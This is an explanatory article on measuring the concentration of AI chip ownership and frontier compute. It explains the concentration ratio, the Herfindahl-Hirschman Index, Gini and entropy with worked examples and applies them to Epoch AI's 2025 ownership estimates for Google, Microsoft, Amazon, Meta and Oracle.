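# Measuring the concentration of AI compute and frontier training runs with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and related measures

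## AI compute, who holds it, and why its concentration is measured

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence, which developers need both to create AI systems and to run them. Its concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of it. Economists have long measured concentration with a single figure, such as the combined share of the largest holders or the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and competition authorities use such figures when they review mergers. Researchers now calculate the same figures for AI chips and for the largest AI models, some to study prices and competition and others to study political power.

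### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Most public estimates of who has how many come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 on its release in 2022, and the power draw of a single AI chip at around 1,000 watts, about the same as a countertop microwave.

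A single chip is of little use for a large model, so firms install chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast links that let the chips work together on one job. One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

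Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. In a training run, the developer repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model, for example to produce a chatbot's reply. Developers do a good deal of experimenting before either, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that yields a named model as only the last step of a long and expensive search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. A ranking of developers by the size of their chip fleets may therefore differ from a ranking by their largest training runs.

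The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single multiplication or addition, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 model as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that chips handle quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this specification as its yardstick. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them would need 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

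Fleets contain many types of chip, so a simple count would treat an old, slow chip as equal to a new, fast one. The H100-equivalent (H100e) adjusts for this difference in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate instead.

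H100e measures theoretical speed, which can differ widely from speed in practice. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Two firms with equal H100e may be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

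Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to use, so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. (Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 20 million physical chips had shipped by late 2025, but that total is in different units and the match is a coincidence.) The stock tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end capacity had arrived within the previous twelve months, and any holder's share can quickly go out of date.

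### Who holds a chip

In ordinary speech a company "has" a certain number of chips. At least five parties can stand behind that word.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips, though most designers leave the manufacturing to another company, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The owner buys the finished chips and normally runs the data center. A cloud customer rents capacity from the owner. A developer trains AI models on its own chips or on rented ones. A state has legal authority over the place where the chips are located or over the company that owns them.

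Developers rent compute because building data centers is so expensive at the start. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud firms' potential role in AI regulation, uses the term "compute providers" for the entities that own and operate data centers, and its unit is the legal entity rather than the building. Some customers are not developers, such as a bank that rents chips to run somebody else's model. Some owners are also customers. Meta owns a large fleet of chips and also rents from Google and from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud firms and rents them out again to its own customers.

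Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows that the company that owns a data center may not be the one that uses its chips. It holds Nvidia chips with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, used it to develop its own models. In 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The table compares Colossus 1 before and after that deal with Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana where Amazon supplies Anthropic with chips that Amazon designed.

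| Party | Colossus 1 before the deal | Colossus 1 under the deal | Project Rainier, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Nvidia | Amazon |
| Owner | xAI | SpaceX, which absorbed xAI | Amazon |
| Cloud customer | None | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Developer | xAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| State with jurisdiction | United States | United States | United States |

The deal changed the count by developer, moving 300,000 H100e from one competitor to another. It did not change the counts by designer, country or owner, because the chips stayed in place and SpaceX still owns them. SpaceX also became a supplier to a company it competes with, a position Amazon and Google were already in.

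Even a single row of the table can be hard to fill in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that sorts the world's AI chips by company, attributes ownership informally, because outside investors own parts of some data centers (including xAI's) and other sites serve as collateral for loans. Use is even harder to attribute than ownership. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and before 2026 OpenAI took 20% of the revenue from this and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic has similar arrangements with its cloud partners, except that it pays for the computing and books all of the revenue. Epoch AI follows this accounting, so it excludes the Microsoft capacity from OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent capacity in Anthropic's. The choice can shift a developer's estimate by roughly 10 to 25%. The rule is reasonable, but one based on who can redirect the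 chips to other work might give a different answer.

States hold compute in a looser sense than companies do. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes two legal grounds for state authority over compute. Under the territorial principle, a state may govern conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may govern its own companies wherever they operate. Both India and the United States can therefore regulate an American-owned data center in India, but neither necessarily controls the hardware or data inside. Governments can also restrict chips before they reach buyers, as the United States has done since October 2022 with its export controls on advanced AI chips for China.

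The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership figures covers chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic of China. It does not indicate whether the Chinese government owns the chips or where they are located.

### What goes into a share

All measures of concentration start from shares. A share is the amount one holder has divided by the total of everything that counts. The list of holders determines whether two entities count as one holder or two.

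Colossus 1's share of AI compute depends on the denominator. Its 300,000 H100e are 1.5% of the 20 million that buyers had received by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, only 16 million were running by then, and its share was 1.9%. If installation took two quarters, its share was 2.5%. The numerator and denominator should at least count the same thing, such as chips in operation, but published figures do not always allow this.

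Deciding whom to list as a holder takes more judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they barely appear in a list of owners, though both are among the largest users. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses only some of Google's chips, because Google rents many to outsiders and needs others for search and advertising. Whether to list the laboratory or the parent company depends on what the reader wants to find out. Sources also cannot attribute some compute to any holder. In Epoch AI's ownership data, a significant minority of the world's compute falls under "Other", and the data do not show whether that is a handful of sizeable firms or thousands of small ones.

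Concentration can also be calculated from quantities other than H100e. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the number of business relationships that each organisation has, and acknowledges that weighting by revenue would probably have given higher figures. A company with three enormous customers looks minor by number of relationships but dominant by revenue.

### Two questions about the same number

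The economic question is whether sellers can raise prices or shut out rivals. If a few firms own most of the chips that are for rent, they may be able to charge well above cost, or refuse capacity to a developer whose models compete with their own. Competition authorities, courts, economists and the developers who have to rent all ask this question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists ways incumbents could hold back new laboratories, including control of scarce compute, exclusive supply deals and product bundling.

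Concentration makes such conduct easier but does not prove that it is happening. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity while supply was tight. Such a shortage raises prices however many sellers there are.

The political concern is that a few actors could control a technology on which public power may come to depend, more than that they could overcharge for it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that once AI systems run through the economy, the government and the military, the goals built into them will shape the future. If a few people choose those goals, they could make all the important decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize a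 state. Its list of risk factors includes concentration between AI projects and concentration within the leading ones. Market shares are relevant only to the first, because they don't show whether one executive or a broad board directs what a company's chips do.

Others raise the political question for less dramatic reasons. Governments are concerned about dependence on foreigners. India's data center policy calls for domestic hosting to protect national interests, and the European Commission treats home-based data centers and clouds as essential to sovereignty. Human rights scholars are concerned about scrutiny. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that university groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their most advanced systems, even as those systems begin to influence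 public policy. Formal academic freedom does little to help researchers who lack the compute to test those claims.

The answers to the two questions can differ. A cloud company that charges modest prices and serves every customer gives a competition authority little to object to, but a government that runs its administration on the company's chips may still depend on it too much to oppose it. Power can also be exercised without any change in price. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, observes that at the upstream end of the chain, where raw materials are refined, the relevant unit is the country rather than the firm, and that the country exerts its power by granting or withholding export licenses.

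Both camps, despite their different concerns, use compute shares partly because outsiders can estimate them. Chips are physical goods with makers, buyers and delivery dates, and the companies involved report at least some of their sales. Nobody can make similar estimates for talent or good research ideas. Chips and computing time also account for 54 to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown. Compute shares are the best available data on how the industry is divided.

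Another reason to measure the concentration of compute is that economic concentration may lead to political power, an older idea that *Artificial Intelligence* traces through two economists. Albert Hirschman, for whom the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is partly named, argued in 1945 that a large state can gain political power by drawing smaller partners into lopsided trade and then exploiting their dependence. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to, since that influence helps protect its position. If they are right, a high economic concentration figure is a reason to look for political trouble. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the link also depends on whether customers could go elsewhere, whether the holders would act together, and whether the law could stop them, none of which the figure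 measures. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of ways to measure power, notes that the HHI captures how unevenly a quantity is spread but not the holders' positions in a network or the coalitions they might form.

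## The concentration ratio, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and related measures

Suppose five cloud companies own all the AI chips in a small country. A has 40%, B 30%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. A measure of concentration reduces these shares to a single number, which always loses some information. The common measures differ mainly in what they leave out.

### Adding the largest shares, or squaring all of them

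The concentration ratio, CRn, is the combined share of the n largest holders. For the four largest,

CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

where s₁ is the largest percentage share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. The invented market has a CR1 of 40%, a CR2 of 70% and a CR4 of 95%.

The ratio needs only the sizes of a few leading firms and the market total. But Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, point out that the choice of n is arbitrary, and that CR4 is the same whether the market has 10 firms or 10,000. A different n can reverse which of two industries looks more concentrated. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, gives an example from American data for 1947. The three leading cigarette makers held a larger share of their industry's fixed assets than the three leading car makers did of theirs, but the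 largest car maker held a larger share than the largest cigarette maker.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index uses every share. With N holders in the market,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

For the invented market this is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. A market with a single owner would score 100², or 10,000, and one with very many tiny holders would score close to 0. Academic papers often write shares as fractions, which puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns 2,850 into 0.285.

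Two markets with the same CR4 can have very different HHIs. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a blog post, gives the example of an industry in which one company has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. Its CR4 is 80%, and its HHI is 2,820. If the four leaders had 20% each instead, the CR4 would still be 80%, but the HHI would be only 1,620. A CR4 of 80% is compatible with any HHI from just above 1,600, when the four leaders are equal and all their rivals tiny, to just under 6,400, when one leader has nearly all of the 80%. Conversely, as Rosenbluth noted, many different values of CR4 fit a single HHI.

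One reason for squaring the shares, rather than raising them to some other power, comes from ecology, where the statistician Edward Simpson published the same formula in 1949 as a measure of species diversity. The sum of squared shares is the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. In the invented market, two chips picked at random have a 28.5% chance of belonging to the same company. Adajar and colleagues regard this interpretation as the most intuitive foundation for the HHI, though they concede that picking three at a time would give cubes.

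Economists have another answer, from the Cournot model of competition. In this model, several firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to produce assuming the others will not change their output. Each firm's profit margin, (price − marginal cost) ÷ price, then equals its fractional share divided by ε, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1%. The industry's average margin, weighted by share, is therefore the sum of squared shares divided by ε. If ε were 1.5, the average margin in the invented market would be 0.285 ÷ 1.5, or 19%.

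The model fits AI compute poorly in at least one respect, because data centers have heavy fixed costs. According to Adajar and colleagues, competition in industries with heavy fixed costs and low marginal costs may push prices down only to average total cost, which leaves them well above marginal cost even when no firm makes unusual profits.

### Who invented the index

Albert Hirschman introduced the index in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he argued that lopsided trade gives large states political power. He used it to measure how concentrated countries' imports and exports were among their trading partners. He wanted to measure "control by the few", and existing measures of income inequality did not suit that purpose. A few producers can control a market because the shares are very unequal or because there are only a few producers, and Hirschman wanted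 a measure that rose in both cases. His version was the square root of the modern index.

Orris Herfindahl used the plain sum of squares in his 1950 Columbia University dissertation on the American steel industry. Gideon Rosenbluth, a student there at the same time, credited the index to him in 1955. Rosenbluth later learned of Hirschman's book and tried to correct the record in 1961, but by then the name was established. In "The Paternity of an Index" (1964), Hirschman complained that economists were naming his index after Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

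Accounts differ on whether Herfindahl knew of Hirschman's work. Adajar and colleagues write that he did not, whereas Conversable Economist reports that Herfindahl's dissertation mentions it in a footnote. Both could be right if Herfindahl came across Hirschman's book after working out the index himself.

### The number of holders and their inequality

Hirschman's two routes to control by the few can be separated algebraically. The average share in a market of N holders is 100/N. Write each share as that average plus a deviation, so that sᵢ = 100/N + dᵢ. The deviations add up to zero, so squaring and summing the shares gives

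HHI = 10,000/N + (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)

The coefficient of variation, V, is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average. By that definition, the sum of the squared deviations equals V² × 10,000/N. Substituting this gives the formula that Rosenbluth put in a footnote in 1955:

HHI = 10,000 × (1 + V²)/N

In the invented market, the average share is 20%, the deviations from it are 20, 10, −5, −10 and −15 points, and V² is 0.425. The formula gives 10,000 × 1.425/5 = 2,850, as before. If the five companies were equal, V would be zero and the HHI would be 2,000. So 2,000 points come from the number of companies, and 850 from the differences between their shares.

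The HHI alone does not show this split. A market with four equal holders has an HHI of 2,500, and so does one in which a single holder has just under 50% and 99 small holders divide the rest equally. The small country's government might deal quite differently with these two markets, since it could play the four equal suppliers against each other but would face one dominant supplier in the second market.

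In 1969 the economist Morris Adelman proposed inverting the index. The effective number of holders, which he called the "numbers equivalent", is 10,000 divided by the HHI. It is the number of holders with equal shares that would produce the same HHI. For the invented market it is 3.5. By the formula above it also equals N/(1 + V²), so it is lower than the actual number of holders whenever shares are unequal.

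The effective number is easier to picture than the HHI, and it can give a different impression from a concentration ratio. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, three companies make all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, and the HHI is 4,174. The effective number is 2.4 rather than 3 because the largest company has about 57% of the market. Cloud infrastructure has an HHI of 1,410, about the same as a market of seven equal firms, although the top three firms' combined share of 63% suggests a tight oligopoly.

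### How the index responds to changes

Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest holders. Company A has 40% of the invented market's chips but contributes 1,600 of the 2,850 points, or 56%, while Company E contributes less than 1%. Errors about small firms therefore have little effect on the HHI. If E were really five separate companies with 1% each, the HHI would fall by only 20 points, compared with 800 if A were really two companies with 20% each. Analysts with limited time should spend it on the largest holders, and especially on checking whether what looks like one large holder is really several.

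When holders with shares a and b combine, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab. If A bought E, the index would rise by 400 points. It would rise by 900 if B bought C, even though neither is the leader. Merger authorities use both this increase and the level of the index in their thresholds.

Small holders also matter little when a source lumps them together as "Other". *Artificial Intelligence* squares the named shares and leaves the combined remainder unsquared, which treats the remainder as countless tiny holders and so gives a lower bound. If D and E appeared only as "Other, 15%", this method would give 2,725. Treating them as a single company would give 2,950, and the true figure lies between the two.

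The index does not depend on the holders' names. If A and B exchanged shares, the HHI would remain 2,850, although a different company would lead the market. A flat line over several years may mean that nothing happened, or that one set of leaders replaced another. Nor does it matter whether the leader is a state agency or a start-up, or whether the five companies own parts of one another. (A modified HHI adds a term for such stakes.)

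The HHI also does not measure absolute size, because it is calculated from shares. If every holder's stock of AI compute had tripled during 2025, as the world total did, the HHI would not have changed, even though each holder could have run three times as many models.

When a published figure gives only the HHI, the leader's share can still be bounded. It cannot exceed the square root of the HHI, because its square is only one part of the sum. It also cannot be less than the HHI divided by 100, because that is the average of the shares weighted by the shares themselves, and the largest share cannot be below an average. For the invented market, the limits are 28.5% and 53.4%, and the leader's actual share is 40%. That range is wide enough to justify separate dominance measures, which measure the leader's position directly.

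### The normalised HHI, the Gini coefficient and entropy

The normalised HHI removes the part of the index that comes from the number of holders:

Normalised HHI = (HHI − 10,000/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

The normalized index is 0 when all holders have equal shares and 10,000 when one holder has everything. The invented market scores (2,850 − 2,000) ÷ 0.8, or about 1,063. Because the normalized index measures only inequality among holders, it is 0 for two equal holders and also for a thousand, which makes it a poor measure of control by a few holders.

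The Gini coefficient also measures inequality, usually of incomes. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of holders' shares, divided by 100 × N. The ten differences in the invented market add up to 180 points, so the Gini is 180 ÷ 500 = 0.36. It is 0 when all holders have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many holders has almost everything. Rosenbluth objected to using it for monopoly problems. If a tenth of the firms in an industry control 95% of output, that tenth may be one firm or a hundred, and a hundred are much more likely to compete.

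Entropy comes from information theory, where it measures how surprising the next symbol in a message is on average. With p for a share written as a fraction, and ln for the natural logarithm,

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

Entropy is 0 for a single owner and ln N for N equal owners, so a higher value means less concentration. The invented market has an entropy of 1.39. Raising e to that power gives an effective number of 4.0 owners, compared with 3.5 from the HHI, because entropy gives small owners more weight.

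Both belong to a family of effective numbers that Leslie Hannah and John Kay described in 1977. To calculate one, you raise each fractional share to a power α, add up the results, and raise the total to the power 1/(1 − α). Setting α to 2 gives Adelman's effective number, and as α approaches 1 the result approaches the entropy version. As α approaches 0, every holder counts equally and the result approaches N, which is 5 here. As α becomes very large, only the leader matters and the result approaches 1 divided by its share, or 2.5. So the same five companies amount to anything from 2.5 to 5 effective holders, depending on how much the small ones should count.

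The table adds five companies with one chip each to the invented market, as might happen if a researcher searched the trade register more thoroughly.

| Measure | Five companies | Plus five tiny ones | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR4 | 95% | 95% | Total held by the leaders | Division among the leaders and among the rest |
| HHI | 2,850 | 2,850 | Number and inequality, mostly at the top | Which of the two caused the result |
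| Entropy | 1.39 | 1.39 | The same, with more weight on small holders | Which of the two caused the result |
| Normalised HHI | 1,063 | 2,056 | Inequality, mostly at the top | Fewness |
| Gini | 0.36 | 0.68 | Inequality across all holders | Fewness |

The new companies own practically nothing, so nobody's power over the market has changed. But the Gini and the normalised HHI have nearly doubled, because both measure how far the shares are from an equal split, and that split is now among more companies. Both therefore depend heavily on how many small companies the researcher lists.

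An index proposed by Rosenbluth and by Marshall Hall and Nicolaus Tideman adjusts the Gini for the number of holders. It equals 1 ÷ (N × (1 − Gini)), which corresponds to an effective number of 3.2 in both columns. In 1967 Hall and Tideman set out six conditions that a measure of concentration should meet. Their own index and the HHI met all six, but the Gini did not. They saw no theoretical reason to prefer either their index or the HHI over the other.

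The choice of measure often matters little for ordinary industries. Adajar and colleagues recount that Hall and Tideman ranked 446 American industries by the concentration ratio, the HHI and their own index, and every pair of rankings had a correlation above 0.9. Still, 23 industries moved by more than 90 places when the measure changed, so the choice can matter in a study of a single industry.

### A test on a map of AI organisations

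*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports several of these measures for the same data, and the results look contradictory at first. It divides a network of AI companies into slices by subject. The table shows four of these slices, with the HHI converted to the 10,000 scale.

| Slice | Organisations | Gini | Share of the top tenth | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 540 | 18.4 |
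| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 360 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 260 | 38.2 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 120 | 83.1 |

Compute and hardware have a Gini of 0.881, which would be extreme for any country's incomes, and an HHI of 540, which is far below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Both are correct, because the shares are very unequal but there are so many organisations that the HHI is still equivalent to 18 effective holders. If all 740 organisations had equal shares, the HHI would be 13.5. The actual figure is 40 times as high, so V² is about 39 by Rosenbluth's formula.

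The top tenth consists of 74 organisations, and if they divided their 85.5% equally, the HHI would be about 100. The rest of the 540 comes from inequality among the 74. Even so, the largest organisation can have no more than 23% of the total, the square root of 540. The Rosenbluth and Hall-Tideman index, which puts more weight on the tail, would give an effective number of about 88 organisations.

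The Gini coefficient and the HHI also rank investment and data differently. Investment is slightly more unequal by the Gini, but data is more than twice as concentrated by the HHI because it has barely a quarter as many organisations.

The paper's account of change over time has the same problem. It reports that the Gini coefficient, the top-tenth share and the effective number all rose for the whole network between December 2022 and June 2026, and concludes that concentration is increasing. But a rising effective number means a falling HHI. All three measures can rise together if many small organisations join the network, which increases inequality while lowering the HHI. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for inequality but not for control by a small number of organisations.

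The shares in this map are shares of business relationships, not of chips. A language model extracted the relationships, such as supply contracts, investments and partnerships, from news articles, press releases and company blogs. Each type of relationship between the same two companies counts at most once per month, so Microsoft's investment relationship with OpenAI, which appears in 48 months, counts 48 times. The dollar amount doesn't affect the count. Press reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026 ranged from about $20 billion to $100 billion, and either amount would count as one relationship.

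Relationships also differ from chips because each one involves two parties. If the shares add up to 100%, as the paper's benchmark for equality implies, a company that took part in every relationship would have a share of only 50%, and its partners would hold the other half. The HHI could therefore never exceed 5,000, so a score of 540 is not comparable with a score of 540 for the ownership of chips.

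The choice of starting organisations also affects the result. The researchers searched Google month by month for news about 36 "seed" organisations, all model providers by the paper's definition. The seeds include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but not TSMC, AMD or Oracle. A contract between TSMC and AMD enters the data only if a search for one of the seeds returns a document that mentions it. This inflates the seeds' shares relative to everyone else's and tends to raise the HHI. But every seed gets the same number of searches with the same cap on results, even though Nvidia is far larger than Numenta. This narrows the gaps between the seeds and tends to lower the HHI. It is hard to know which effect is larger without a second map built from different seeds.

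The paper treats the effective number of 27.6 in the models slice as a sign that coverage is fairly good, because it is below 36, and says a figure above 36 would have suggested gaps. This inference is weak because better coverage of companies outside the seed list would add to their shares, and could itself push the effective number above 36.

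## Computing the index for ownership of AI chips

No company publishes a full list of the AI chips it owns, so any ownership index has to use estimates. Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database gives quarterly estimates from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. To produce them, Epoch AI works out how many chips the vendors sold, then divides them among the buyers.

### How many chips the vendors sold

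Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures describes how Epoch AI estimates those numbers. It splits the revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200), that price was about $28,000 in 2024, so every $1 billion of Hopper revenue corresponds to about 35,000 chips.

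One check on the result is a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model may be low by about 0.9 million H100e on net. This is around 4% of the world total, which is close for an estimate of this kind.

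Epoch AI uses different methods for other vendors. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and press reports, and the price per chip from the cost of production plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on the company's own disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it has deployed, and for Huawei on analysts' counts. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because they make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

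### Who bought them

Epoch AI attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It groups Huawei's chips and the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market into a single category for Chinese customers.

The owners of Nvidia's other chips are harder to identify because many companies buy them, often through firms that assemble servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from financial analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft in January 2025. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data center products, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only these, which puts Microsoft's share of data center revenue at about 21%.

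Epoch AI then compared these shares with the buyers' capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

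The shares must also add up to the totals Nvidia reports to investors. For much of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data center revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that slightly over half came from its top five customers, a group that includes Meta. Adding Meta had barely raised the group's share of revenue, so Epoch AI lowered its estimates of all five companies' shares for that quarter.

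A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If they account for a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the five companies' chip counts by 3% to 6%.

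For most of 2025, this process attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. These shares are less reliable because the analysts' estimates mostly describe 2024, whereas about two thirds of the world's AI chips arrived in 2025. Nvidia's disclosures limit the possible error in the five companies' combined share, but they constrain the split among the five much less.

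Epoch AI can estimate CoreWeave's fleet more directly because CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts the added megawatts into chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

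Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates every holding, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the median of the results, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

### The index at the end of 2025

The five hyperscalers' combined share (CR5) rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world total at roughly a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The table uses a world total of 20 million H100e and lightly rounded holdings from the database, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

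| Owner | Million H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| Five named owners | 14.25 | 71.25% | 1,239 |
| Residual | 5.75 | 28.75% | Depends on who owns it |

The named owners give an HHI of about 1,240, equivalent to eight equal owners. Google contributes half of the points. Replacing the rounded figures with Epoch AI's more precise medians, 4.98 million for Google and 2.31 million for Meta, would raise the index by only 2 points.

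Google's share has probably been rising. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024. The world total tripled in 2025, so it must have been near 6.7 million at the start of that year, which gives Google a share of about 20%. Its contribution to the index therefore rose from about 415 points to 625 during 2025. Meta's share fell from about 12% to 11% in the same year, even though its fleet nearly tripled.

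Epoch AI has also published a lower CR5 of about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference may come from a mistake it later corrected. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e. Dividing 14.25 million by 21 million instead of 20 million gives 68%. The same mistake would lower the index to 1,124. Because the index squares each share, a 5% error in the total changes it by nearly 10%.

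### What the residual can add

The residual of 5.75 million H100e is larger than Google's holding. Its effect on the index depends entirely on how many owners share it.

| Assumption about the residual | Points added | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny owners | 0 | 1,239 | 8.1 |
| CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla listed separately, the rest tiny | 26 | 1,265 | 7.9 |
| As lumpy as possible with no owner larger than Oracle | 139 | 1,378 | 7.3 |
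| One owner | 827 | 2,066 | 4.8 |

For the second row, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owns 852,000 H100e (a share of about 4.3%), xAI 550,000 (about 2.8%) and Tesla 120,000 (about 0.6%).

The third row is an upper bound. For a fixed total share, the sum of squares is highest when the share is split among as few owners as possible. If none of the remaining owners holds more than Oracle's 5%, the highest sum comes from five owners with 5% each and one with 3.75%, which gives 5 × 25 + 14 = 139 points. The 5% ceiling is reasonable because Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave, which is smaller than Oracle, is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. Using CoreWeave's share as the ceiling for owners not yet listed would lower the maximum HHI to about 1,354.

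The true figure is probably nearer to the second row than the third. The rest of the residual includes Chinese companies, dozens of small cloud firms, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave benefits from that claim, but a brief review by Epoch AI also found no close rival among them. About 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", Nvidia's label for projects that build a country's own AI capacity. Companies own most of these projects, even where governments promote them, so they do not form one large public owner.

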